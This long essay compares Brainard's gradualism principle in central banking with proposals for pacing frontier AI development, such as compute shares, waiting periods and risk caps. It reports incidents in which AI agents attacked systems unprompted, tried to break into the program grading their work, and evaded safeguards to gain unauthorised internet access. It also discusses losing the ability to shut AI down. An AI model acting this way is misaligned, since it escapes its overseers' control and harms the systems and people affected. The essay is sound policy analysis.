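In 2018 Powell combined the two approaches into a single piece of advice. A central bank that is unsure of its policy's effect should start with a somewhat smaller dose, with two exceptions:

- when it is trying to avoid a severe event, such as a financial crisis or a long period at the lower bound;
- when people's expectations of inflation threaten to drift away from the target.

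In these cases doing too little is worse than doing too much. Powell thought that in a crisis, promising to do "whatever it takes" would probably work better than promising to take cautious steps towards doing so. But he didn't think the research provided an explicit rule. Fed staff had found in simulations that no single simple approach works well across all the plausible ways officials might misjudge the economy.

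The exceptions are easier to apply in hindsight. In 2021 most measures of longer-term inflation expectations stayed fairly close to the Fed's target, so officials relying on the second exception would have had little warning. By mid-2008 a crisis had already begun, but officials disagreed about how serious it would become. A central bank that waits for clear proof that an exception applies may act too late to get the benefits of early action.

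### India's debate over Brainard

In April 2026 Sanjay Malhotra, governor of the Reserve Bank of India, listed Brainard's principle among those that guide the bank's policy. A war in West Asia, which supplies half of India's crude oil imports, had pushed up energy prices. He described the principle accurately but called it "the policy of gradualism", which is different. He also named persistent inflation as an exception and warned that a gradual response could make expectations harder to manage.

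In *Monetary policy in a time of heightened uncertainty*, presented at a conference in Zurich in May, Malhotra (2026) argued that a sharp early rate rise needlessly reduces output if the price shock is temporary, but that inflation expectations may become unanchored if the central bank waits too long. The central bank would therefore ignore the direct effect of higher energy prices, but tighten policy if the increase spread to wages, transport and prices in general.

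Economists at the State Bank of India, the country's largest commercial bank, had already pointed to the cautiousness bias, in which a problem gets worse because people expect a weak response. SBI Research's *Monetary policy in times of uncertainty* (2026) also quotes a member of India's rate-setting committee as saying that households' expectations of inflation three months ahead had risen by 0.6 points, although their expectations for a year ahead were still fairly stable. Yet SBI Research thought the governor might have meant much the same as it did. Its main proposal was to support the rupee rather than raise interest rates quickly, because a weaker currency makes imports more expensive.

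BasisPoint Insight, an Indian financial news site, was more critical. It argued that markets may read visible caution as tolerance of inflation, and that the bank may then have to make larger moves from a worse position. This goes a little further than the research it relies on, by Dupraz and colleagues. In that research, caution can lead to larger moves in the policy rate but not in the real rate.

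A day earlier, the same site had published a more favourable reading. In *Is India's Energy Shock the Same as the Pandemic Shock?*, Ram (2026) saw the speech as a defence of India's whole inflation-targeting system, which aims for 4% but tolerates 2% to 6%.

The two sides disagreed about how long high energy prices would last and how quickly people would come to expect more inflation. Brainard's argument matters less to this disagreement than either side suggests. The strongest reason for India to wait was that higher interest rates can't increase the supply of oil, and that would be true even if the central bank knew exactly what effect they would have.

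### The Fed's insurance cut of 2025 and the rises of 2026

After the Fed cut rates in September 2025, a reporter asked Powell whether the cut was insurance against a weaker labour market. He replied that one could think of it "in a way as a risk-management cut" (Federal Reserve, *Transcript of Chair Powell’s Press Conference*, 2025). Officials' forecasts for unemployment and inflation had hardly changed since June, and their growth forecast had risen slightly. But the risk had changed, as average job growth had fallen to 29,000 a month, from about 150,000 in the figures available at the previous meeting.

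Powell also worried that the labour market could deteriorate suddenly. Firms were laying off few workers but also hiring few, so if layoffs began, laid-off workers would struggle to find jobs and unemployment could climb quickly. The Fed cut rates early as insurance, but only by a small amount. There was little support for a half-point cut, which Powell said was for times when policy is in the wrong place and must move fast. CFR's *Divided Fed Reaches Consensus on Risk Management Cut* (2025) notes only one dissent, from President Trump's latest appointee.

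By August 2026 unemployment was 4.1%, about 0.3 points below its average in the second half of 2025. Inflation had risen to 3.8%. In the Federal Reserve's *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee* (2026), staff attribute the rise in inflation over the year mostly to tariffs, energy prices and demand for technology goods linked to building AI infrastructure. The 2025 rate cut may have helped protect jobs, or the labour market may have steadied without it. The cut may also have added slightly to inflation.

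The Fed then had to decide how fast to respond to inflation. In July 2026 it left its rate unchanged, although three officials voted for a rise (CBS News, *Federal Reserve holds interest rates steady, but 3 officials vote for hike*, 2026). In September it voted unanimously to raise the rate by a quarter-point, to between 3.75% and 4%. Its chair, Warsh, said that the Fed must be confident that underlying inflation is moving towards its target "clearly and at sufficient speed" (Federal Reserve, *Transcript of Chairman Warsh’s Press Conference Opening Statement*, 2026). Under this standard, doubt about whether inflation is falling is a reason to act rather than wait.

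But in October the Fed paused to gather more information. *For the first time since 1992, a Fed governor and president dissented* (Gioino, 2026) reported Warsh's view that the "monetary medicine" was starting to work. The two dissenters wanted another rate rise immediately.

The minutes of that meeting show growing concern among officials, a large majority of whom worried that inflation could last even if the effects of energy prices, tariffs and AI construction faded (Rugaber, 2026, *Fed minutes*). A few thought this might require a more restrictive policy than they were expecting (Schneider, 2026, *Fed policymakers focused on inflation risks in October*).

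At the September meeting, measures of longer-term inflation expectations were still consistent with the 2% target, so under Powell's rule the Fed could continue with small rate changes. Tetlow's analysis would support a stronger response if officials thought inflation might be very persistent. Nearly all officials expected a quarter-point rise in December, and two raised the possibility of a half-point rise.

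## What corresponds to the interest rate, the target and the lower bound in AI

The Fed officials who disagreed about raising interest rates in October 2026 had the same tool, the same 2% target and decades of evidence about what rate changes do. Anyone deciding how fast AI should advance has almost none of this. The table gives the closest match for each part of the monetary problem. These matches are inferences, since people who propose AI restrictions don't usually describe them in these terms.

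| Part of the problem | Monetary policy | Closest match in AI | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | The policy rate | The share of compute that companies may spend on making models more capable | No government has used it |
| Uncertain effect | How far a rate rise lowers inflation | How long a restriction delays dangerous capabilities, and how much the delay reduces risk | Two uncertain links, and the second might do harm |
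| Target | Inflation of 2% | None agreed | People disagree about what to measure as well as the right number |
| Persistence | Inflation that carries over into next year | Capabilities that nobody can uninvent, and unused chips and methods that pile up during a restriction | The problem can speed up by itself |
| Nonlinear danger | The lower bound | A point after which restriction no longer works | Nobody knows where it is, and it may move |
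| Cost of error | Recession or inflation, usually temporary | Loss of control over AI, or loss of its benefits | Either might be permanent |
| Past record | Decades of rate changes | A disclosed training delay and a 14-day trial | Too little to estimate an effect |
| Decision-maker | One central bank | Several companies and governments | One can undo another's restraint |

### Four ways to slow AI development

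*How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) sets out four options for the US government. It comes from the AI Futures Project, a research group that models how AI progress might unfold.

- **A temporary pause.** Companies would have to use all their compute to serve outside customers, which would leave none for training new models.
- **Minimum shares of compute.** At least 70% would go to serving customers and 25% to safety research with published results. That leaves 5% for capabilities research, meaning work that makes models more capable.
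- **A lag.** Companies could use a model for AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier.
- **A cap on assessed risk.** Independent assessors with the access of an employee would estimate the danger from each company, which would have to stay below, for example, a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month.

The group suggests using the pause as a stopgap, moving on to either the shares or the lag, and introducing the risk cap last because it takes the most preparation.

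The compute shares are the closest thing to a policy rate. A government could raise the customer share from 70% to 80% or lower it to 60%, and the AI Futures Project recommends adjusting it as auditors measure how fast capabilities are growing. The safety share would start at about 5% and rise once the publishing rules proved workable. Under those rules, the regulator would not have to judge which research is about safety, because a company that used this compute for capabilities research would be giving the results to its competitors. A pause sets the customer share at 100%, its maximum, so a government can change how long a pause lasts but not how strong it is.

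Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, developed this option for the same group in November. Companies would disclose how they use their compute, auditors would check the figures, and a cap would limit the share going to capabilities research. In their illustration, that share falls from 64% to 19%, and a slider runs from "Faster" to "Slower".

A limit set as a fixed share of compute weakens over time, however, because total compute keeps growing. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of agreements to pause AI, assumes that compute doubles every six months and that the pace of research rises with the square root of compute. Suppose a company cuts capabilities research from 50% of its compute to 10%, which is the 5% the AI Futures Project would allow plus another 5% that the group assumes would leak from safety research. Under Gan's assumptions,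 research slows to about 45% of its earlier pace, but growth in compute alone restores the full pace in about 14 months. Better AI researchers would restore it sooner. A government would therefore have to keep tightening the limit to hold the pace steady.

The policy rate is also a price, whereas these limits are quotas. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* proposes a tax on research compute that rises as a company approaches a hard cap, which is closer to a price. Companies would then decide which research was still worth paying for, much as borrowers decide which investments are still worth making when interest rates rise. The essay favours caps where harm jumps and taxes where it rises smoothly. It also notes that a tax becomes less effective as AI research becomes more valuable.

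A lag can be changed by as little as a day. Amodei wants an initial lag of 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could lengthen. A lag also has the advantage of slowing progress most when new models are much better at research than old ones, which is when progress is likely to be most dangerous. Brainard's case for doing less weakens, and can disappear, when a tool is strongest just as the problem is largest. Limits on compute shares, by contrast, produce most of their delay at lower capability levels, where the AI Futures Project thinks time is less valuable.

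The risk cap is also a number, but it resembles an inflation target more than a policy rate, because it sets an outcome and lets each company choose how to meet it. In August the AI Futures Project thought a well-run version would be the ideal system. By November its blog had published an argument against adopting it for now. Westover (2026) objects in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a dangerously capable model is safe.

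### Two uncertain links

An AI restriction has to delay dangerous capabilities, and people then have to use the delay to reduce the danger. Both links are uncertain.

For the first link, Lifland (2026) estimates in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that a waiting period of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. A 14-day wait would delay them by about two weeks and four weeks, respectively. These are the medians of wide distributions, and they assume that the wait applies to every improvement in a model. Delaying a pretraining run by six weeks would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because other research continues. Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15% cap on capabilities research, starting in January 2027,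 would gain about a year.

The second link depends on safety productivity, meaning how much a given amount of safety research reduces the chance of catastrophe. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years. In Gan's model, a year of safety research at the usual level cuts the danger at every later stage by 64%. Gan chose this figure to match a scenario by the AI Futures Project and did not estimate it from data.

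Under Brainard's formula, if the two links are independent, their effects multiply, and so do the shares of the full response that doubt about each would justify. For example, if doubt about the first link alone would justify 80% of the full response, and doubt about the second alone would justify 50%, doubt about both would justify 40%. The share is lower still if a slowdown might also make matters worse, for example by letting less careful developers catch up.

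### No agreed target, record or authority

Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, supports developing practical ways to pace AI but says that "no one knows what that means". One candidate for a target is pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before its later training. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies agree on limits based on loss and other measurements, and promise not to cross each limit until they could better understand and monitor their models.

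Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, responded by publishing Anthropic's figures for pretraining loss, but pointed out that this measure doesn't depend on the later stage of training, in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. A company could also manipulate the measure. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the example of a highly capable model that never uses the letter Z, which would score infinitely badly on their measure and so would not be restrained by a limit. They expect auditors to catch anything that obvious but worry about subtler tricks. They would still welcome the limit as part of a wider system.

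A target for risk would be closer to what people care about, but a monthly target doesn't limit the total. A 1% risk per month at each of three companies adds up to about 42% over 18 months and 60% over 30. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* models the choice between deadlines and limits of this kind. Unlike an inflation target, the 1% figure isn't a level that society wants or considers acceptable. The AI Futures Project based it on what the United States might achieve alone while staying ahead of China, and calls it "enormously high".

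The record of past interventions in AI is very short. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported the training delay on 30 November, and Anthropic has committed to trying the 14-day wait as an experiment. Estrella and Mishkin's estimate for interest rates used four decades of data, whereas the average effect and variance for AI restrictions come from models and judgement, often those of people who favour a restriction.

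No one has a central bank's authority to set the pace of AI progress, although *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* assumes that some central body would decide how much to slow it. Amodei's plan requires action by individual companies, then by democratic governments, and finally by governments worldwide. In Gan's model, two countries can end up racing even when both would be better off pausing, because racing is the best response to a rival that races.

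### How bad is each kind of mistake?

Brainard's penalty is the same for doing too much as for doing too little. Garga, Herbst and colleagues, in *Monetary Policy, Uncertainty, and Communications*, say that central bankers may be able to rely on their main forecast when risks are balanced, but need to weigh the risks explicitly when one side is worse.

Two essays from November 2026 disagree about whether too much or too little regulation of AI is worse. Katja Grace (2026) argues in *Live disagreements with people around me* that the stakes of too much regulation are "minuscule" next to those of too little, and that a society that stopped AI would be unlikely to leave it stopped for long. On that view, the squared penalty is badly wrong because it treats errors in both directions equally. In the earlier example, Brainard's reduction disappeared once doing too little was three times as bad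 as doing too much, and Grace's ratio is far higher.

wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, a pseudonymous essay, takes the opposite view. It argues that progress depends on investors' confidence, so a pause would probably end the boom and make it hard to restart. It regards never developing superintelligence as worse than a moderate risk of extinction. If this is right, too much restriction could also do permanent harm.

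The objection that a pause would cause a lasting slump is hard to reconcile with another common one, that progress would surge when the pause ended. Which is more likely probably depends on how long the restriction lasts and whether companies can keep earning money, as they could under a rule that reserves most of their compute for customers. Neither essay gives evidence that would settle the size of the two harms, a stopped industry and extinction, but only the first might be reversed.

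### Two readings of "gradual"

Brainard's formula seems to imply opposite conclusions about the same decision, with mild restrictions if the policy is restricting AI and slower development if the policy is building it.

Let x be the pace of AI development, from 0 for a complete halt to 10 for full speed. Suppose the best estimate of the right pace is 6. Uncertainty grows with the distance from some baseline b, so

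expected penalty = (x − 6)² + v(x − b)²

and the best pace is (6 + vb) / (1 + v). If restriction is the policy, doing nothing means full speed and b is 10. If building is the policy, doing nothing means a halt and b is 0.

| Uncertainty (v) | Best pace if restriction is the policy | Best pace if building is the policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 0.25 | 6.8 | 4.8 |
| 1 | 8.0 | 3.0 |

Both columns apply Brainard's formula correctly. Uncertainty pulls the pace towards the baseline, where outcomes are most predictable, and the columns differ only in which baseline they use. Uncertainty is a reason to restrict less if the baseline is full speed, and a reason to build more slowly if it is today's level of capability.

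### Doing nothing is not neutral

In Sack's model, a central bank is least uncertain about the effects of the policy rate it has just observed. Leaving the rate alone keeps the economy near conditions it knows, at least for a while, although a fixed rate becomes looser in real terms if expected inflation rises. In AI, the familiar setting is the current level of capability. Unrestricted development moves away from that level, because each new model extends capabilities to a level that nobody has observed.

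The speed of departure can change too. Amodei says AI has advanced "drastically faster" since about the summer of 2026, mainly because it increasingly helps to build its successors. Gan's model illustrates what this could mean for a government that waits for data. It covers the period from when AI can automate the engineering work in AI research to when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed this takes 18 months. The first half of the rise in capability takes about 15 months, while the second half takes three and contains three quarters of the danger. These numbers are assumptions, but in such a case fairly reassuring experience in the first 15 months would be a poor guide to the last three.

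So the first column's premise, that unrestricted development adds no uncertainty, looks false for AI that speeds up its own development. The second column's premise isn't quite true either, because a halt in one country doesn't stop its rivals and existing models can still do harm. Gan separates the danger of having a powerful model in use, which builds up every month, from the danger of training a stronger one, which builds up with each step in capability. A pause stops only the second. People learn about a technology both by waiting and by scaling it up, as in the model in *Technology Speed Limits* (2026), so a pause also gives up one way of learning.

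The formula can include uncertainty about both new capabilities and the effects of restrictions. With v at 0.25 for each, the best pace is 5.7, close to the 6 that would be best under certainty, because the two effects nearly cancel. If v is 1 for new capabilities and still 0.25 for restrictions, the best pace falls to 3.8. Brainard's argument therefore supports slower building when new capabilities are harder to predict than the effects of slowing down. That seems likely if AI is already speeding up its own development, though nobody has measured either kind of uncertainty. It was less clear in 2023, when, as Amodei argues, models were too weak for people to learn much from a pause about controlling stronger ones.

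### What a restriction leaves behind

When a central bank adds stimulus early, some of the benefit carries over to later periods. Time gained by slowing AI may carry over less well, because chips and research methods keep improving during a restriction. Researchers call the resulting stock of unused advances an overhang, and it can produce rapid progress once the restriction ends. In Gan's model, a company that resumes capabilities research after a year's pause has four times the compute and moves twice as fast from the same starting point.

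Larsen and colleagues say that almost every proposal for slowing AI creates an overhang. A limit on pretraining loss leaves better algorithms unused, a cap on research compute leaves chips that companies can switch back to research, and a lag leaves stronger models in reserve. A short pause that ends well before AI becomes dangerous may therefore not lengthen the period when safety research is most useful, and could shorten it. But a longer slowdown may reduce demand for chips and so slow the growth of the overhang.

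An overhang weakens the case for acting early, just as cutting interest rates as insurance is worth less when only half of the stimulus lasts. But what people learn about safety carries over, so a restriction is still worthwhile if the extra time reduces risk by more than the later surge adds.

### Candidates for the lower bound

In AI, the equivalent of the lower bound would be a point at which governments run out of ways to restrict development. At least four points could qualify, and none is a fixed number that officials can know in advance.

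**A rival catches up.** The AI Futures Project estimates that the US leads China by four to eight months. It thinks China would take about a year to catch up if the US halted, because much of China's progress comes from American models and methods. A central bank can keep a rate cut in place, but each month of a halt uses up some of that time, which is a reason to save some for when a halt matters most. The limit also depends on how the leader slows down. In Gan's model, a leader that spends just under 1% of its compute on capabilities research is never overtaken, although the time it could halt completely without being overtaken still shrinks. If American companies can't protect their models from theft, slowing down while they improve security might lengthen the lead.

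**An agreement stops holding.** Suppose both countries pause but keep adding compute. In Gan's model, a country that cheated at the start would need 12 months to reach the frontier, but one that cheated after two years would need less than six. The other side would have less time to respond, so deterring cheating takes more monitoring. After month 18.9, that monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth. Halving the price of monitoring moves the date to month 31.8, and doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. These dates are less precise than they look, because Gan assumes the values each country places on survival and control. They also matter only if a temporary lead is valuable, because in the model the original leader still reaches the final level of capability first, even if it doesn't respond to the cheating for the full three-year pause.

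**Enforcement becomes impractical.** Frontier AI now depends on large amounts of compute from a narrow supply chain, which gives governments considerable leverage, according to *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*. As chips and algorithms improve, more groups can afford to reach a given capability. This limit arrives gradually, and at different times for different capabilities. A government might still be able to restrict the most advanced models after losing control of weaker but dangerous ones.

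**People can no longer shut the AI down.** The AI Futures Project suggests two early signs of this, which it admits are vague: a chief executive can't turn off the company's own data centre, and the US government can't shut down frontier AI companies. A central bank knows when it has reached the lower bound and can ask the government to spend more, whereas a company may not know it has lost control until it tries to shut the AI down, and there may be no other institution able to help.

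Westover compares waiting for clear danger to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge, when the brakes may work less well than expected. Suppose a car needs either 25 or 75 metres to stop, with equal chance. The average is 50, but the driver should start braking at least 75 metres from the edge. Here, uncertainty about how well the tool works is a reason to act earlier, because stopping 50 metres short of the edge does little harm and going over it is fatal. The driver can see the edge, but a government restricting AI would also have to estimate how far away the danger is, and stopping short could do much more harm.

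## The case for slowing AI in small, adjustable steps

Westover's driver should brake early because stopping short of the cliff does little harm. People who think a hard stop could itself do great harm would rather slow AI a little, watch what happens and adjust. Their argument has four premises:

- Nobody knows precisely how much a given restriction would delay dangerous AI or reduce the danger.
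- A small restriction shows people what a larger one would do.
- A large mistake is very costly in either direction.
- Governments or companies can tighten or lift a restriction before a mistake does serious damage.

In Brainard's formula, doubt about a restriction's effect is a reason to restrict less, but it is a weaker reason if unrestricted development is even harder to predict. Doubt alone doesn't justify tightening gradually, because people also need to learn from each step and have time to take the next one.

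### Amodei's plan

The leading practical proposal comes from Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, who in September 2026 proposed slowing the rate at which companies make their models more capable, so that safety work can keep up. His reasons were AI's growing role in building its successors and an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems without being asked to and tried to break into the program grading their work. The damage was minimal, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar flaws could take over the entire internet.

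In 2023 an open letter asked all AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense then, because the models of 2023 couldn't act coherently on their own or deceive people to any significant degree. Studying them to make later AI safe would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Today's models do show such behaviour, so researchers could make good use of extra time.

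In November, Amodei outlined a US law based on five principles, which would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, summarises them:

1. Companies assess the risks whenever they start training a frontier model or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents.
2. The government or licensed testers examine models, and can block both their release and internal training.
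3. Outside evaluators work inside the companies with access like an employee's, much as supervisors do in banks.
4. After training a significantly more capable model, a company waits before using it to improve later ones.
5. Companies may not train or deploy models above certain levels of capability until safety and security have improved to match.

The waiting period best fits the argument for small steps, because an agency could lengthen it beyond the initial 60 to 90 days. The fifth principle is less gradual because it could stop a company's next model altogether, although the company could end the stop by improving its safeguards. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that Amodei prefers this approach to limiting research compute because it gives companies a reason to make their models safer. The approach would need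 an agreed measure of capability, and pretraining loss is one candidate.

Amodei gives three reasons for rejecting a general pause. Authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, people would miss out on great benefits, and he believes that companies can build AI safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed this. None of these reasons concerns doubt about how well a restriction would work, so his case is quite different from Brainard's. It depends heavily on the belief that safe development is possible. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei asserts this belief more than he argues for it.

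Anthropic has already taken some steps on its own. It will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for capabilities research, though safety researchers can use the model immediately. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) links the choice of 14 days, rather than the proposed 60 to 90, to pressure from investors and competitors. Anthropic is also moving more than 100 additional staff to safety and security work, according to *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026).

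Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. If there are six more generations of models between the time self-improvement takes off and the time Anthropic can no longer stop its AI, a 14-day wait for each would add 84 days. Waits of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months, so a small first step could grow into a substantial delay. But these figures assume that research makes no progress during the waits. Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, expects the longer wait to add only about two months, although his estimate covers the period before AI fully automates AI research.

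### What a small step can teach

The 14-day wait is probably too short for anyone to measure its effect on AI progress. If full automation of AI research were 18 months away, the two-week delay that Lifland expects would be less than 3% of the remaining time. METR's estimates of Anthropic's recent pace range from 1.1 to 2.9 times its earlier pace, so a 3% change would be too small to distinguish from noise.

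The trial can still be useful in practice before a law makes the wait compulsory. It may show whether a company can keep a new model out of capabilities research while safety researchers use it, and whether those researchers get much done in the meantime. But it provides little information about multiplier uncertainty.

In Sack's model, the Fed can learn from quarter-point cuts because it sees the full effect of each one before making the next. An AI company wouldn't see the effect of a wait until at least the next generation of models, and by then its methods and compute would have changed too. The effect of a longer wait would be easier to measure. Comparing companies with different waits might also help, but there are only a few frontier companies, and they learn from one another.

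### Irreversible steps

People also need to learn about the AI itself, which they can do by building and using more of it or by taking time to study what they already have.

Suppose a new technology is equally likely to be good or bad. In each of two periods, a company can run it at any scale from 0 to 10. Each unit of scale brings society a benefit of 3 per period if the technology is good and a harm of 2 if it is bad. After the first period, people may find out which it is. The table gives society's expected total benefit under three sets of assumptions. In all three, the company chooses the scale that is best for society in the second period.

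| How people find out | Can the company scale back? | Start at 0 | Start at 1 | Start at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By using it at a scale of at least 1 | No | 5 | 14.5 | 10 |
| By waiting | No | 15 | 14.5 | 10 |
| By using it at a scale of at least 1 | Yes | 5 | 15.5 | 20 |

A small first step is best when people can learn only by using the technology and can't undo what they have built. If they can learn enough by waiting, it is better not to start yet. If the company can scale back, it should start at full scale and stop if the technology proves harmful.

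*Technology Speed Limits*, by the economists Andrew Koh and Sivakorn Sanguanmoo, analyses a general version of the problem in which people learn both ways and scaling up cannot be reversed. In each period, a company decides how far to scale up. It knows at least as much as the regulator, but it takes more risk than society would want because it bears too little of the harm or captures too much of the gain.

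In the example, suppose the company bears only half of any harm. Its own expected gain is then 20 if it starts at a scale of 10 and 15.5 if it starts at 1, so it will start at 10 unless someone prevents it. The regulator can cap the scale at 1 in the first period, then raise the cap to 10 if the technology turns out to be good or keep it at 1 if not.

Koh and Sanguanmoo call such a rule an adaptive speed limit because it caps how much the technology can grow in each period, and the cap changes with the evidence. The regulator sets the cap at the scale it would choose if it ran the technology itself, with only its own information and no way to scale back later. The company may expand more slowly than the cap allows, but not faster.

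They prove two theorems about this rule. The first is that no other rule, including any tax, guarantees society a better result when the regulator doesn't know what the company has learned or exactly what it wants. If the company knows nothing extra, the regulator can do no better than run the technology itself, and the cap achieves the same result. If the company knows more, it may choose to stay below the cap. Society would then want it to hold back too, because the company is more willing to take risks than society is.

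The second theorem applies when the technology has a finite number of possible scales. Of all the rules with this best guarantee, the speed limit is the only one the regulator would never have reason to replace later. So the regulator doesn't have to commit in advance, unlike a central bank that promises to keep rates low.

These theorems support scaling up the technology in small steps, not introducing restrictions in small steps. In the example, the regulator cuts the company's chosen scale by 90% on the first day. If it phased the cap in and allowed a scale of 7 in the first period, society could not go back below 7 even if the technology turned out to be bad. An adaptive speed limit can therefore start strict and loosen as people learn more.

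The regulator in this model also has no multiplier uncertainty. It can observe the technology's scale and enforce the cap perfectly. It knows what society would gain or suffer at each scale, and can put a probability on the technology being bad. There is only one company, so no rival can keep expanding while it waits. None of this holds for AI, where people don't agree on how to measure capability or on how likely a catastrophe is. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be, who should set them and how to enforce them.

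They agree with Amodei that the 2023 letter was premature, because people have since learned a great deal from more powerful models, which have not caused significant harm. But a good outcome is weak evidence that a risk was worth taking, just as a year without a slump is weak evidence that a rate cut helped.

### Learning about harms by using AI

Other economists reach different conclusions about how fast people should adopt AI, largely because they assume different things about learning. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman (2024) assume that society learns about harms over time, as in the second row of the table. They find that adoption should be gradual, typically starting slowly and then speeding up. If the harms are large and grow with the technology's productivity, faster improvement is a reason to adopt it more slowly.

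Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes instead that people can discover AI's harms only by using it, and are more likely to discover them the more widely they use it. If people can reverse adoption, this favours adopting AI quickly. Suppose each unit of use brings a benefit of 1, but also a harm of 3 if AI is harmful. If use would reveal nothing about whether AI is harmful, people should adopt it only if the probability of harm is below a third. If full adoption for one period would settle the question, it is worth trying even when that probability is close to a half, because people can stop if AI proves harmful.

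If adoption is irreversible, a regulator who expects AI to do more good than harm should allow less of it at first than if there were nothing to learn. A regulator who expects more harm than good may want to allow a little, to find out whether that expectation is right.

Gans has in mind harms such as job displacement, misinformation and cyberattacks, which society can notice and respond to. The case for learning through use fails if the first clear sign of danger is a catastrophe. Smaller incidents can give an earlier warning, as the attack by OpenAI's agents did, but such a warning isn't guaranteed.

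Frontier AI doesn't fit just one row of the table. Companies had to build capable models before anyone could study them, which is learning by doing. If Amodei is right that today's models are an "almost endless gold mine of insight", researchers can now learn a lot by waiting. That would make slowing down more useful than it was in 2023, whatever the size of the steps.

### What delay costs

In *The AI Dilemma*, Charles Jones (2024) weighs the benefits of AI against the chance that it causes human extinction. In one example, using AI makes people 10% richer each year but carries a 1% annual risk of extinction. Another year of AI is then worthwhile as long as a year of life is worth less than ten times a person's annual consumption. Jones estimates that it is worth about six times annual consumption today. This ratio rises as people get richer, because extra consumption then matters less to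 them compared with staying alive.

The answer depends heavily on how fast this happens. On one standard assumption, people should use AI for 40 years and accept a total extinction risk of about one in three. On another, they should stop after four and a half years, with a total risk of about 4%. If AI also helps people live longer, they should accept more risk. Jones treats the risk as known, so people would learn nothing from a small step, but the example shows how much they could lose from an unnecessary restriction.

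Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) considers the interests of people alive today and compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. About 0.75% of the world's population dies each year. If superintelligence could prevent those deaths, then by a simple count of lives, a year's delay would be worthwhile only if it reduced the chance of AI killing everyone by more than 0.75 percentage points.

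Suppose that chance starts at 10%, and each year of safety research cuts the remaining chance by 64%, the figure Gan assumed. The first year of delay reduces it by 6.4 percentage points, the second by 2.3, the third by 0.8 and the fourth by 0.3. Three years of delay would then be worthwhile, but a fourth would not. A much longer delay could be worthwhile if future generations also count, or if superintelligence would take decades to extend people's lives.

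Bostrom finds that it is often best to move quickly to highly capable AI and then pause briefly before deploying it fully. He warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good. His approach puts most of the delay at the end, whereas a constant 14-day or 60-day wait would spread it over every generation of models.

These drawbacks are a good reason to avoid restrictions that achieve little, but a year of unnecessary delay is still far less harmful than extinction.

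### Can the next step come in time?

AI companies can change their plans quickly. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September after one got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised internet access. Anthropic postponed its next model without a similar incident. But both companies acknowledge that slowing down hurts them competitively. Anthropic's CEO, Amodei, calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic may not be willing to take much larger steps alone.

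A company that chooses its own steps also has a reason to keep them small. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that Anthropic is winning the race it proposes to slow, and questions whether the industry should regulate itself. Before Anthropic announced its own delay, it suggested a global mechanism for slowing AI, and the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told *Scientific American* that he didn't think the call was genuine. The delay is some evidence against his view, but it doesn't answer Karpf's objection.

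A law could bind all American frontier companies at once, but passing a new one for each step would take too long, which is why Amodei wants an agency to be able to lengthen the wait. Even an agency might be too slow. If the wait started at 14 days and the agency doubled it every three months, the wait would take nine months to pass 90 days. In Gan's scenario, three quarters of the danger falls in the last three months, when the agency would have time for only one doubling. It would therefore have to start lengthening the wait while the evidence still looked fairly reassuring.

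Lifting a restriction can be difficult too. People may blame an agency for an accident it failed to prevent, but they are less likely to blame it for a medical treatment that arrives a year late. The agency may therefore keep a limit for too long. Koh and Sanguanmoo's second theorem doesn't rule this out, because it assumes a regulator who wants exactly what is best for society.

### If AI progress doesn't run away

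All of this matters less if AI is not about to accelerate rapidly. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will change society over decades, as electricity and the internet did. They say that organisations adopt new technology slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous, and that AI systems can learn many tasks only through slow experience in the real world.

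Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to focus on resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it. Better cyber defences, for example, protect against attacks by both criminals and AI agents. They oppose efforts to keep powerful AI in a few hands, because a society that depends on a few companies suffers more if one fails. They also want governments to make reducing uncertainty a goal in itself, by funding research on risks and monitoring how people use AI. Governments should prefer policies that help whether or not the more alarming forecasts are right.

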